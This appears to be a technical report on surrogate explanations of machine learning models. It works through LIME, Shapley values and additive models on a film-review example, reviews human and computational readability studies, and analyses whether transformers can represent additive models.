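# Four Requirements for Surrogate Explanations: Interpretability, Learnability, Parameter Recovery and Efficiency

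## Surrogate explanations and the four requirements

A surrogate explanation is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one. People read the simple model's parameters as an account of how the complex model behaves. For example, the complex model might be a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the simple one a list of words with a number beside each. People can't interpret the network's millions of weights by looking at them, but they can read the list. If the list closely predicts the network's outputs, its numbers are evidence of how each word affects the classification. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start by observing that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex model needs a separate "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original.

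Surrogate explanations are still in use. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses a linear surrogate to work out which attributes drive the choices of large language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general, including descriptions of a network's internal circuits, as surrogates for the system they describe.

A surrogate explanation depends heavily on the choice of simple model. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proposed four requirements for this model: interpretability, learnability, recovery and efficiency. Stating them exactly requires some formal definitions.

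### Local function approximation

The general definition comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. Let $f$ be the model under explanation, $x_0$ the input whose prediction needs explaining, and $G$ the surrogate class, for example all linear models. A random alteration $\xi$, drawn from a distribution $Z$, turns $x_0$ into a nearby input $x_0 \oplus \xi$; on text, the alteration might delete some words. A loss $\ell$ measures how far a candidate $g$ is from $f$ on the altered input. The explanation is the candidate with the smallest expected loss:

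$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The only condition on the loss is that its expected value is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every altered input. Han and colleagues call this framework local function approximation. They showed that eight popular explanation methods fit the definition, all with linear models as the class, and differ only in the neighbourhood $Z$ and the loss. A global surrogate is defined the same way, but with a distribution that covers all inputs of interest rather than only those near one input.

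### A worked example

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For text, it works by deleting words. Take the review "Funny, warm, overlong" and a classifier that returns a probability $p$ that the review is positive. The log odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero when the two classes are equally likely, positive when the positive class is more likely, and unbounded in both directions. Each of the three words can be kept or deleted, so the review has eight versions, and running the classifier on each gives eight outputs. The outputs below are invented for illustration.

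| Words kept | Classifier's log odds | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| funny | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| warm | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| overlong | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| funny, warm | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| funny, overlong | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| warm, overlong | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| all three | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The surrogate's input for each version is a 1 for every word kept and a 0 for every word deleted. Least squares finds the offset and three weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. If all eight versions count equally, a word's weight is the average change in output when that word is added to each combination of the other two. For "funny" the four changes are 2.0, 1.2, 2.4 and 1.2, so its weight is 1.7. The weights for "warm" and "overlong" are 1.3 and −1.7, and the offset is 0.1. Someone reading the weights would conclude that "funny" and "overlong" cancel and that "warm" decides the result.

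The last column of the table shows where the surrogate goes wrong. "Funny" raises the log odds by 2.0 on its own but by only 1.2 when "warm" is also present. This is an interaction, meaning that the two words' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and no choice of three weights can express it.

A real review has far too many versions to try them all, so LIME samples. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default implementation step by step. It draws at random how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of each; by default it does this 5,000 times. Every altered text then receives a weight that shrinks as more words disappear. With $s$ of $d$ distinct words deleted, the weight is

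$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

A weighted linear regression produces one coefficient per word. It includes a penalty on large coefficients, which has little effect at this sample size. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in the explanation.

For the three-word review, the formula gives a weight of 0.76 to texts with one deletion, 0.24 to texts with two and almost nothing to the empty text. Refitting the classifier's same eight outputs with these weights changes the coefficient of "funny" from 1.7 to 1.48, "warm" from 1.3 to 1.08 and "overlong" from −1.7 to −1.61. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width $\nu$, and in one of their experiments the coefficient of the word "came" is negative near $\nu = 0.1$ and positive above 0.2.

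The example also differs from LIME in that it fits the log odds rather than the probability. Log odds suit an additive surrogate because probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a case with two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so a surrogate fitted to probabilities gives both cues too little credit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also fits its linear surrogate to log odds.

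### Linear models, additive models and Shapley values

Applied to whole texts, a linear model on tokens has the form $F(t) = b + \sum_i w(t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word), $w$ gives each token a fixed weight and $b$ is an offset. Two copies of "funny" therefore contribute twice as much as one. An additive model, or GAM (generalised additive model), has the form $F(t) = b + \sum_i w_i(t_i)$, so a token's weight may also depend on its position. In both models, a token's contribution doesn't depend on which other tokens are present.

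Shapley values reach additive scores by another route. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's payout among its players. Christoph Molnar, in the chapter *Shapley Values* of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, pictures the features of an input entering a room in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction at the moment it walks in. Lundberg and Lee write this as

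$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ runs over the subsets without feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

In the review, "funny" enters first in a third of the orderings and adds 2.0. It enters last in another third and adds 1.2. In the remaining third it enters second, adding 1.2 after "warm" and 2.4 after "overlong". The average is 1.67, and the same calculation gives 1.27 for "warm" and −1.73 for "overlong". These three numbers sum to 1.2, which is exactly the difference between the full review and the empty text. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property and meet two further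 conditions on how attributions behave. They also found the weighting of altered inputs under which a linear regression returns Shapley values, which is the basis of KernelSHAP. Shapley values are therefore also a linear surrogate, fitted with a different weighting from LIME's.

Molnar warns that a Shapley value is not the change in output when a feature is removed, and that Shapley values, unlike LIME, come with no prediction model. Leemann and colleagues nevertheless read them as an implicit linear model, in which deleting feature $i$ should lower the output by $\phi_i$. In the example, this fails for "funny" because deleting it from the full review lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.0, a drop of 1.2 rather than 1.67. The reading is convenient because it puts every attribution method to the same test, but someone who only wants to divide up credit for one prediction isn't using Shapley values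 to predict what happens when a feature is deleted.

That test is fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. For the equally weighted fit above, the mean squared error over the eight versions is 0.07. Leemann and colleagues delete up to ten random tokens from a text and compare the predicted change in output with the observed one. Fidelity can be poor even when the weights look sensible. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* checked additive surrogates of a decision model's log odds on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and found that the median fit accounted for only a third of the weighted variance.

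### What a transformer computes

Transformers are the architecture behind most language models, and whether a surrogate suits them depends on a few details of how they combine tokens. The model looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token in the text. Practical models add a position embedding, a vector that depends only on where the token stands. From each token's embedding an attention head then computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The attention weight of token $j$ for token $i$ compares the query of one with the key of the other:

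$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q_i \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division, known as the softmax, makes the weights for each token sum to one. The head's output $s_i$ is therefore a weighted average of value vectors, whatever the length of the text. The model adds this output to the token's own embedding and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. Deeper models repeat these steps in each layer.

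To classify a text, the model converts the final vector at a single position into one number per class, called a logit. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log odds. Models like BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, use the first position, which holds a special classification token. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a one-layer classifier of this type. GPT-2 and similar models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, use the last position. As Leemann and colleagues point out, the output of a one-layer model depends only on the embedding at the position used and the attention average there, so the other tokens affect the output only through that average.

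A beginning-of-sequence token, which is not part of the text, complicates this a little. LLaMA and Mistral put one before the text and some other language models do not, according to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026). This token can receive a lot of attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with it always first rely on it to collect attention, while models trained without it concentrate attention on whatever token comes first, though slightly less strongly. When the token is present, the weights on the text's own tokens sum to less than one, and their sum can change as the text grows.

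### The four requirements

Leemann and colleagues' first requirement is interpretability, which means the surrogate should be simple enough for people to understand its parameters directly. The parameters are the explanation, so a surrogate explains nothing to people who cannot understand them. Choosing a simple model class does not guarantee interpretability. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noted that people may not be able to understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features.

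The paper defines a surrogate as learnable if common transformers can easily represent it. It includes this requirement because a function that is hard for the model to represent will probably describe the model with low fidelity. But the word "learnable" usually implies more than this definition requires. An architecture can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it, but can learn the function only if ordinary training finds such a setting or one close to it. Proving that the setting exists therefore doesn't show that training will find it.

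Recovery means that if the model itself belongs to the surrogate class, the fitted parameters should equal the model's own. Han and colleagues had adopted much the same condition as a sanity check and as their guiding principle for choosing between explanation methods. Their condition is that a method should return a perfect explanation if the class contains one. Bordt and von Luxburg, in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), prove a result of this form for Shapley values and additive models without interactions.

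The last requirement, efficiency, is that estimating the surrogate should take little computation, even for larger models. Exact Shapley values, by contrast, require the model's output on every subset of the features, which means 1,048,576 model calls for a review of 20 distinct words.

Learnability and recovery are most useful together. Suppose a chemist trains a model on measurements of drug activity to find out how parts of a molecule affect that activity. If the relation in the data belongs to the surrogate class, learnability is supposed to ensure that the trained model learns it, and recovery is supposed to ensure that fitting a surrogate to the model returns the right parameters. With recovery alone, the explanation may describe the model correctly while the model has learned something other than the relation in the data. Even if the model has learned the right relation, the fit may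 return the wrong parameters unless recovery also holds. Recovery also requires the model to belong to the class, so a guarantee for linear surrogates does not apply to transformers if no transformer of interest computes a linear function.

Fidelity is separate from all of this and is measured on one model, one fitted surrogate and one set of inputs. High fidelity does not guarantee parameter recovery. Suppose the neighbourhood in the film example always deleted "funny" and "warm" together. The best linear fit would then have a mean squared error of 0.01, better than the 0.07 above, but it would determine only the sum of the two weights, 3.0. Weights of 1.7 and 1.3 would fit as well as weights of 3.0 and 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general problem as a lack of identifiability, where incompatible explanations achieve the same error.

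Learnability does not guarantee fidelity, and a surrogate may have high local fidelity without it. An architecture that can represent every surrogate in a class can usually represent many other functions, and training may produce one of those instead. If the architecture cannot represent the class, a surrogate from that class may still approximate the model closely on a small neighbourhood, and local methods such as LIME rely on this possibility. Leemann and colleagues hold that additive surrogates cannot have high fidelity on transformers. But matching a function exactly on every possible sequence is much harder than predicting the effect of a few deletions from one review with a small error. How much the exact result implies for the local task depends on how wide a neighbourhood the explanation has to cover.

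## What makes a surrogate's parameters readable

Leemann and colleagues state the interpretability requirement in one sentence, which does not specify who the reader is, how many parameters are acceptable or what the reader should be able to do with them. They argue that their surrogate, which gives each token two scores, meets the requirement because of the "intuitive relation" between the scores and the output. Other researchers have tried to define readability more exactly, but their definitions count different models as readable.

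### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He distinguished two properties that the claim conflates. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of a prediction from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between one feature and the outcome.

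The three-weight surrogate for "Funny, warm, overlong" has both properties. A linear model with a weight for each of 30,000 words is decomposable, but nobody can hold all of it in mind. Its output for a ten-word sentence is still easy to predict, since that takes only ten additions. Lipton notes that a decision tree can similarly be far larger than the path a single input takes through it. He concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

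Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and uses Lipton's terms to classify shallow decision trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable. On text, additive models have many more parameters than linear ones because their weights depend on each word's position. With a vocabulary of ten words and at most 30 positions, as in one of Leemann and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a linear model has 10 weights and an additive model has 300, each as easy to explain as a weight in the linear model.

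### Complexity as a term in the fit

LIME makes simplicity part of the optimisation. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's error on altered inputs, with the closeness weights $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. For a decision tree $\Omega$ might be the depth, and for a linear model the number of non-zero weights. The cap on the number of words in a text explanation is the strictest case: $\Omega$ is zero for up to $K$ words and infinite beyond that. The algorithm first picks $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, but they use a constant.

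The limit can remove the word that matters most to the reader. In the equally weighted fit of the film example, "warm" has the smallest weight, so the best fit with $K = 2$ drops it. The mean squared error rises from 0.07 to 0.49, and the offset rises from 0.1 to 0.75. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but its two words cancel exactly and the positive prediction comes entirely from the offset, even though "warm" decided the result.

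### What one weight means

Even a surrogate with very few weights can be hard to read if its output is in log odds. A weight of 1 adds 1 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by about 2.72. The change in probability depends on the starting probability.

| Probability before | Probability after adding 1 to the log odds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
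| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

In a linear surrogate of log odds, a weight's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. The same word can change the probability by 23 percentage points for a borderline review and by 3 for a clearly positive one.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows how a logistic model's weights can mislead people. In its example, a model predicts the risk of a bad outcome, and a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high. Alice's risk is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.25. Both learn that one feature has a weight of 1.61, which means that raising the feature by one unit multiplies their odds by 5. That increase would raise Alice's risk to 0.357 and Bob's to 0.625, so only Bob would become high-risk. Neither could see this from the weight without converting between odds and risk.

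The proposed remedy is to convert log odds into probabilities with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, instead of the usual S-shaped curve. Dividing each weight by about 5.2 then gives a change in probability, so the weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31 for both Alice and Bob.

Researchers at JPMorgan tested AI researchers and practitioners at the firm and analysed the answers of 36 people. Participants saw the weights of a two-feature logistic model beside those of its straight-line version. After three training scenarios, they predicted in six more how each model's output would respond to a change in one feature. They named the direction of the change correctly somewhat more often for the straight-line model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 3 to 16 percentage points. They also judged the size of the change correctly more often for that model, with an interval of 23 to 50 points.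 With the logistic model, the most common answer about size was "don't know".

The researchers deliberately didn't tell participants what kind of model they were looking at. The study therefore shows that log-odds weights are hard to use without a label, but it doesn't test how well the same people would do if they knew the units and had a conversion table. One drawback of the straight line is that it reaches 0 and 1 where the logistic model gives about 7% and 93%, so it can't distinguish a fairly confident prediction from a nearly certain one.

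A surrogate can be fitted in log odds and still give readers probabilities for a particular text. For the full film review, the three-weight surrogate predicts log odds of 1.4, a probability of 0.80. Without "funny", it predicts log odds of −0.3, a probability of 0.43. "Deleting this word lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.43" is easier to understand than a weight of 1.7, but it applies only to that deletion from that review.

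### Correlated features and the choice of unit

A weight also depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. People at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those features the weight on vaccination partly reflects their higher risk. Both signs can be correct, but they describe different associations, and a reader can't tell which from the weight alone.

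The correlations that matter for a local text surrogate are those in the altered inputs it is fitted to. LIME creates these inputs by deleting words at random, so two words that nearly always occur together in real reviews will often appear separately. But when a global surrogate is fitted to real reviews in which "special" and "effects" almost always occur together, the data determine little more than the sum of their weights, so any difference between the two weights may be noise.

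Lipton adds that a model is decomposable only if its inputs are themselves understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the features the classifier uses from the units the explanation uses. A text classifier may use embeddings while its explanation uses words, and an image classifier may use pixels while its explanation uses patches of similar pixels. In one of their examples, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Readers can spot this problem because the explanation uses words rather than the dimensions of an embedding.

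Surrogates for transformers often use tokens, which may be smaller than words. If a tokenizer splits "overlong" into "over" and "long", each piece gets its own weight, and deleting "over" leaves a different word. Adding the two weights gives a score for the whole word only if the pieces don't interact. If the surrogate uses sentences instead, a 300-word review might have only 15 weights, and an interaction such as the one between "not" and "funny" falls within a single unit. But the reader can't tell which words gave a sentence its weight. No choice of unit captures every behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned images as retro, which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

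### Studies of people reading simple models

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested readability separately from fidelity in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. They saw the regression itself, not an approximation of it, so misreadings could not come from a poor fit.

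The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two or eight features and had its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and, for the ten typical test apartments, the same rounded predictions. They guessed each prediction before seeing it, and afterwards gave their own estimate of the price.

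People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. This comparison was not a preregistered hypothesis, but the second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. Many LIME explanations contain more than eight weights.

Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to use it better. Participants with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the opaque eight-feature one, and on typical apartments they would have done better by accepting the predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced the last test apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see that weight corrected the error less than those who couldn't.

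Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Visible weights again made unwarned participants worse at correcting the model, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned. The weights did help the researchers, who designed the misleading apartment after noticing how large the model's weight on bathrooms was. The usefulness of visible weights therefore depends largely on whether the reader is looking for faults in the model or trying to price an apartment.

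The participants were laypeople, and the researchers caution that specialists might behave differently. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using SHAP, which computes Shapley values, and the additive models in InterpretML. They interviewed 6 people about common problems in their work, observed 11 using the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197. According to Jude (2020), who summarised the study for a university course, the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Expertise evidently doesn't guarantee a careful reading, but a study of people using tools can't establish whether the parameters were hard to read or the users trusted them too much.

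In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for statistical models that AI agents, rather than people, can interpret when they analyse data. They wrote 200 tests, each of which gives a language model the printed form of a fitted model and a question about its behaviour, such as its prediction for a given input or the feature that matters most. On the 157 held-out tests, ordinary linear regression scored 69%, a small decision tree 66% and TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, 17%. In one example, the language model had a linear model's full equation but couldn't find the input that would produce a given output. Coding agents then designed new models, one of which scored 71% while predicting almost as accurately as TabPFN.

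These tests used GPT-4o as the reader, which is well behind current models, so a stronger one might not fail the same questions. The scores depend on how the model being read is printed as well as on its form. They measure readability for GPT-4o and may not reflect how readable the models are to people.

### Readability as computational cost

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define interpretability in a way that doesn't depend on a human reader. They consider classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1 and ask how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question for its models falls into a lower complexity class.

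Three of their questions are easy to try on the film surrogate, treating log odds of zero or more as positive:

- **Minimum change:** how few words must change for the class to change? Deleting "funny" takes the log odds from 1.4 to −0.3, so the answer is one.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of words that guarantees the class whatever happens to the others? "Funny" is enough, since even with "overlong" kept and "warm" deleted the log odds are 0.1.
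- **Counting completions:** with some words fixed, how many versions are positive? With none fixed, six of the eight are.

For a linear classifier, we can answer the questions about change and sufficiency by sorting the words by their effect on the score. There is generally no such shortcut for counting versions, and their number doubles with each added word. Barceló and colleagues proved the following results.

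| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the other entries. Most complexity theorists expect none exists, and believe $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P are harder still than NP. The results partly support the usual view that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks, but they don't give an overall ranking of linear models against trees, because the order depends on the question. Counting is also more tractable for linear classifiers than the table suggests, since efficient approximations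 exist for them but not, under standard assumptions, for neural networks.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the analysis to additive models. If every feature has a small fixed set of values, as when a word is either present or absent, the questions about change and sufficiency can be answered in polynomial time, however complicated each feature's function is. If the features are independent, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for the additive score but are #P-complete for the class label, because the threshold that turns a score into a label breaks the additivity. Coarsely rounding the weights makes the label's Shapley values tractable. Even determining whether a feature can ever affect the label is hard in general, since a word may have a non-zero weight that is never large enough to change the label.

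This definition differs most from Lipton's when models are large. A computer can still answer the minimum-change question in polynomial time for a linear classifier with a million weights, although no person could simulate that classifier. Barceló and colleagues do not present their notion as definitive, and they note that it depends on worst cases and on which questions are chosen. Their definition measures what a computer can work out from the parameters, which is useful when software answers the reader's questions but much less so when the reader has only the list of weights.

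### Testing the requirement

The most direct test is simulation, which compares the surrogate's predictions with those people make when given its parameters and some inputs. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested decomposability separately, with questions about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. Either test needs to specify who the readers are, what units the parameters are in and how many parameters there are, because the results for two weights and for eight differed so much. Counting parameters takes less effort, but a count doesn't show whether people mistake log odds for probabilities.

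Leemann and colleagues also compared their scores with the words that human annotators had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews. Agreement shows that the scores pick out words people consider important, but it does not test whether people can use the scores to predict anything. If a model relies on irrelevant words, its explanation should differ from the annotators' choices.

When people are tested on a surrogate, what the test measures also depends on which output they have to predict. Predicting the surrogate's own output tests only readability, so ten random weights would pass as easily as ten accurate ones. If people have to predict the explained model's output instead, they can read every weight correctly and still fail because the surrogate fits that model badly.

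## Whether transformers can represent and learn additive models

An additive surrogate, however readable, explains little about a model that computes nothing close to a sum. Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers have this problem. They prove that a simplified transformer cannot exactly match any nontrivial additive model, and they report that trained transformers failed to learn a linear one. The proof relies on the fact that an attention head averages value vectors, and averaging more copies of the same vector doesn't make the result larger.

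### The proof for one layer

Leemann and colleagues consider a transformer with one attention layer, one head and no position embeddings. They show that it cannot compute an additive model, $F(t) = b + \sum_i w_i(t_i)$, on every text of up to $C$ tokens if some token $\tau$ has a non-zero weight at some position $j \geq 2$. Their proof derives a contradiction from texts that consist of $n$ copies of $\tau$.

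1. Every position holds the same embedding, so every position has the same query $q$, key $k$ and value $v$.
2. All attention scores before the softmax are therefore equal. If their common value is $s$, the softmax gives each copy a weight of $\exp(s) / (n \exp(s)) = 1/n$.
3. The head's output is $\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n} v = v$, whatever $n$ is.
4. The rest of the model receives only this output and the embedding at the position it reads, which is also the same for every $n$. The log odds are therefore the same for every $n$.
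5. The additive model's output changes by $w_j(\tau)$ when the text grows from $j-1$ copies to $j$. That weight is not zero, so the two models disagree on at least one of these texts.

In the film example, the surrogate has an offset of 0.1 and a weight of 1.7 for "funny", so it predicts log odds of 1.8, 3.5 and 5.2 for one, two and three copies of the word. The simplified transformer must give all three texts the same log odds.

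The argument only works if there is a weight that matters from the second position onwards, so it does not cover constant functions or functions that depend only on the first token. Any other function that this kind of transformer computes is not additive.

The theorem rules out an exact match, and the size of the mismatch depends on how much text length varies. Over texts of 1 to 30 copies of "funny", the surrogate's predictions span 49.3, so any constant must differ from at least one prediction by at least 24.65. If the texts contain only one or two copies, a constant can stay within 0.85 of both predictions.

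Repeated words are the simplest case. According to *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), attention without position encodings or a causal mask preserves only the ratio of the tokens in a text, so "10" and "1100" get the same representation. Likewise, "Funny, warm, overlong" written twice must get the same log odds as the original, but the linear surrogate's prediction rises from 1.4 to 2.7.

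### Several heads and layers

Extra heads don't help. Each head returns its own value vector for $\tau$ regardless of the number of copies, so the rest of the model still receives the same inputs.

Leemann and colleagues use induction to handle several layers, comparing a text of $j-1$ copies with a text of $j$ copies. Before the first layer, all positions in both texts hold the same vector. If this is true before any given layer, it is also true afterwards, because attention averages identical value vectors at every position and the feed-forward network then transforms identical inputs. In a decoder such as GPT-2, position $i$ attends only to the first $i$ positions, with a weight of $1/i$ on each, but the weights still sum to one. The classifier therefore receives the same vector from both texts after the last layer, however many layers there are.

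### Position encodings and the start token

Step 1 fails if a token's embedding depends on anything besides the token itself. Leemann and colleagues omit position embeddings from the proof and treat BERT's classification token as an ordinary token. They argue that omitting position embeddings makes little difference in practice.

The proof fails for models with absolute position embeddings, such as BERT and GPT-2, because copies of a word at different positions no longer have identical values. GPT-2's classifier also takes its input from the last position, whose embedding directly indicates how long the text is.

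Relative encodings, by contrast, change only the attention weights. In *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) studied transformers of this kind with a proof very similar to Leemann and colleagues', using an input of identical tokens. The weights may differ between copies, but they still sum to one, so any weighted average of the identical vectors is that same vector. Luo and colleagues concluded that such transformers can't approximate some position-dependent functions at any depth or width. Rotary encodings, which *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) describes as rotations of the queries and keys, also leave the values unchanged. Leemann and colleagues' result therefore extends to models with relative or rotary encodings, provided that the text has no distinct start token.

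The proof fails for any position encoding if the text begins with a distinct start token. The text then consists of one start token and $n$ copies of $\tau$, so the share of attention on the start token can fall as $n$ grows.

### Recovering a sum from an average

The following derivation is original to this report, although published constructions contain its main ingredients. Suppose a head gives every token the same attention score, so that the start token and the $n$ text tokens each receive a weight of $1/(n+1)$. Let the start token's value vector be $(1, 0)$ and let a text token's be $(0, w(t))$, where $w(t)$ is its weight in a linear model. The head then outputs two numbers:

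$$p = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{m}{p} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

The weights from the film example give the following values.

| Text | $p$ | $m$ | $m/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.500 | 0.850 | 1.7 |
| funny funny | 0.333 | 1.133 | 3.4 |
| funny funny funny | 0.250 | 1.275 | 5.1 |
| funny, warm, overlong | 0.250 | 0.325 | 1.3 |

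The feed-forward network only has to divide $m$ by $p$, and the model then adds the offset. If texts have between 1 and $C$ tokens, $p$ stays between $1/(C+1)$ and $1/2$. Division is continuous on that range, so a wide enough feed-forward network can approximate it as closely as required. A transformer with a start token can therefore represent any linear model on texts of bounded length to any desired accuracy. To represent an additive model with position-dependent weights, the transformer also needs position embeddings and one more layer that computes $w_i(t_i)$ before the averaging.

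The model can even avoid the division if the start token receives most of the attention. Let its weight be $a$ times that of any text token. The second number becomes $\sum_i w(t_i)/(a+n)$, and multiplying it by the constant $a$ gives

$$\frac{a}{a+n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

With $a = 3{,}000$ and at most 30 tokens, this is within 1% of the exact sum. That value of $a$ requires an attention score about 8 higher than the others. Trained models concentrate attention in this way. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) cites a finding that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 goes to the first token, although that doesn't show that GPT-2 uses it to compute sums.

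Both quantities in the division appear in earlier work. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that the first layer of a decoder with a start token can recover each token's absolute position without position encoding. The construction gives all tokens equal keys and only the start token a non-zero value, which produces the same reciprocal of length. In *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), uniform attention yields the number of earlier tokens with some property, divided by $i+1$, and separately $1/(i+1)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the count.

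Some recent models don't need a start token for this. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned number for each head to the softmax denominator, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to "off-by-one" attention, which adds a constant to the denominator. With either addition, the attention weights on the text sum to less than one, and for repeated copies of a word the sum rises with the number of copies. Step 3 of the proof fails for these models even without information about position.

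### Is the inversion feasible?

Leemann and colleagues accept that position embeddings can, in theory, let a transformer distinguish sequence lengths. They argue that the feed-forward network would then have to invert the softmax for every possible input sequence, which they consider impossible for networks of realistic size. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and a context of 1,024, there are about $10^{4585}$ sequences. They cite a bound on the number of input-output pairs a two-layer network can represent, which grows roughly as $W \log W$ for a network with $W$ weights. For a feed-forward layer of BERT's size, the bound is about 35 million, up to a constant factor.

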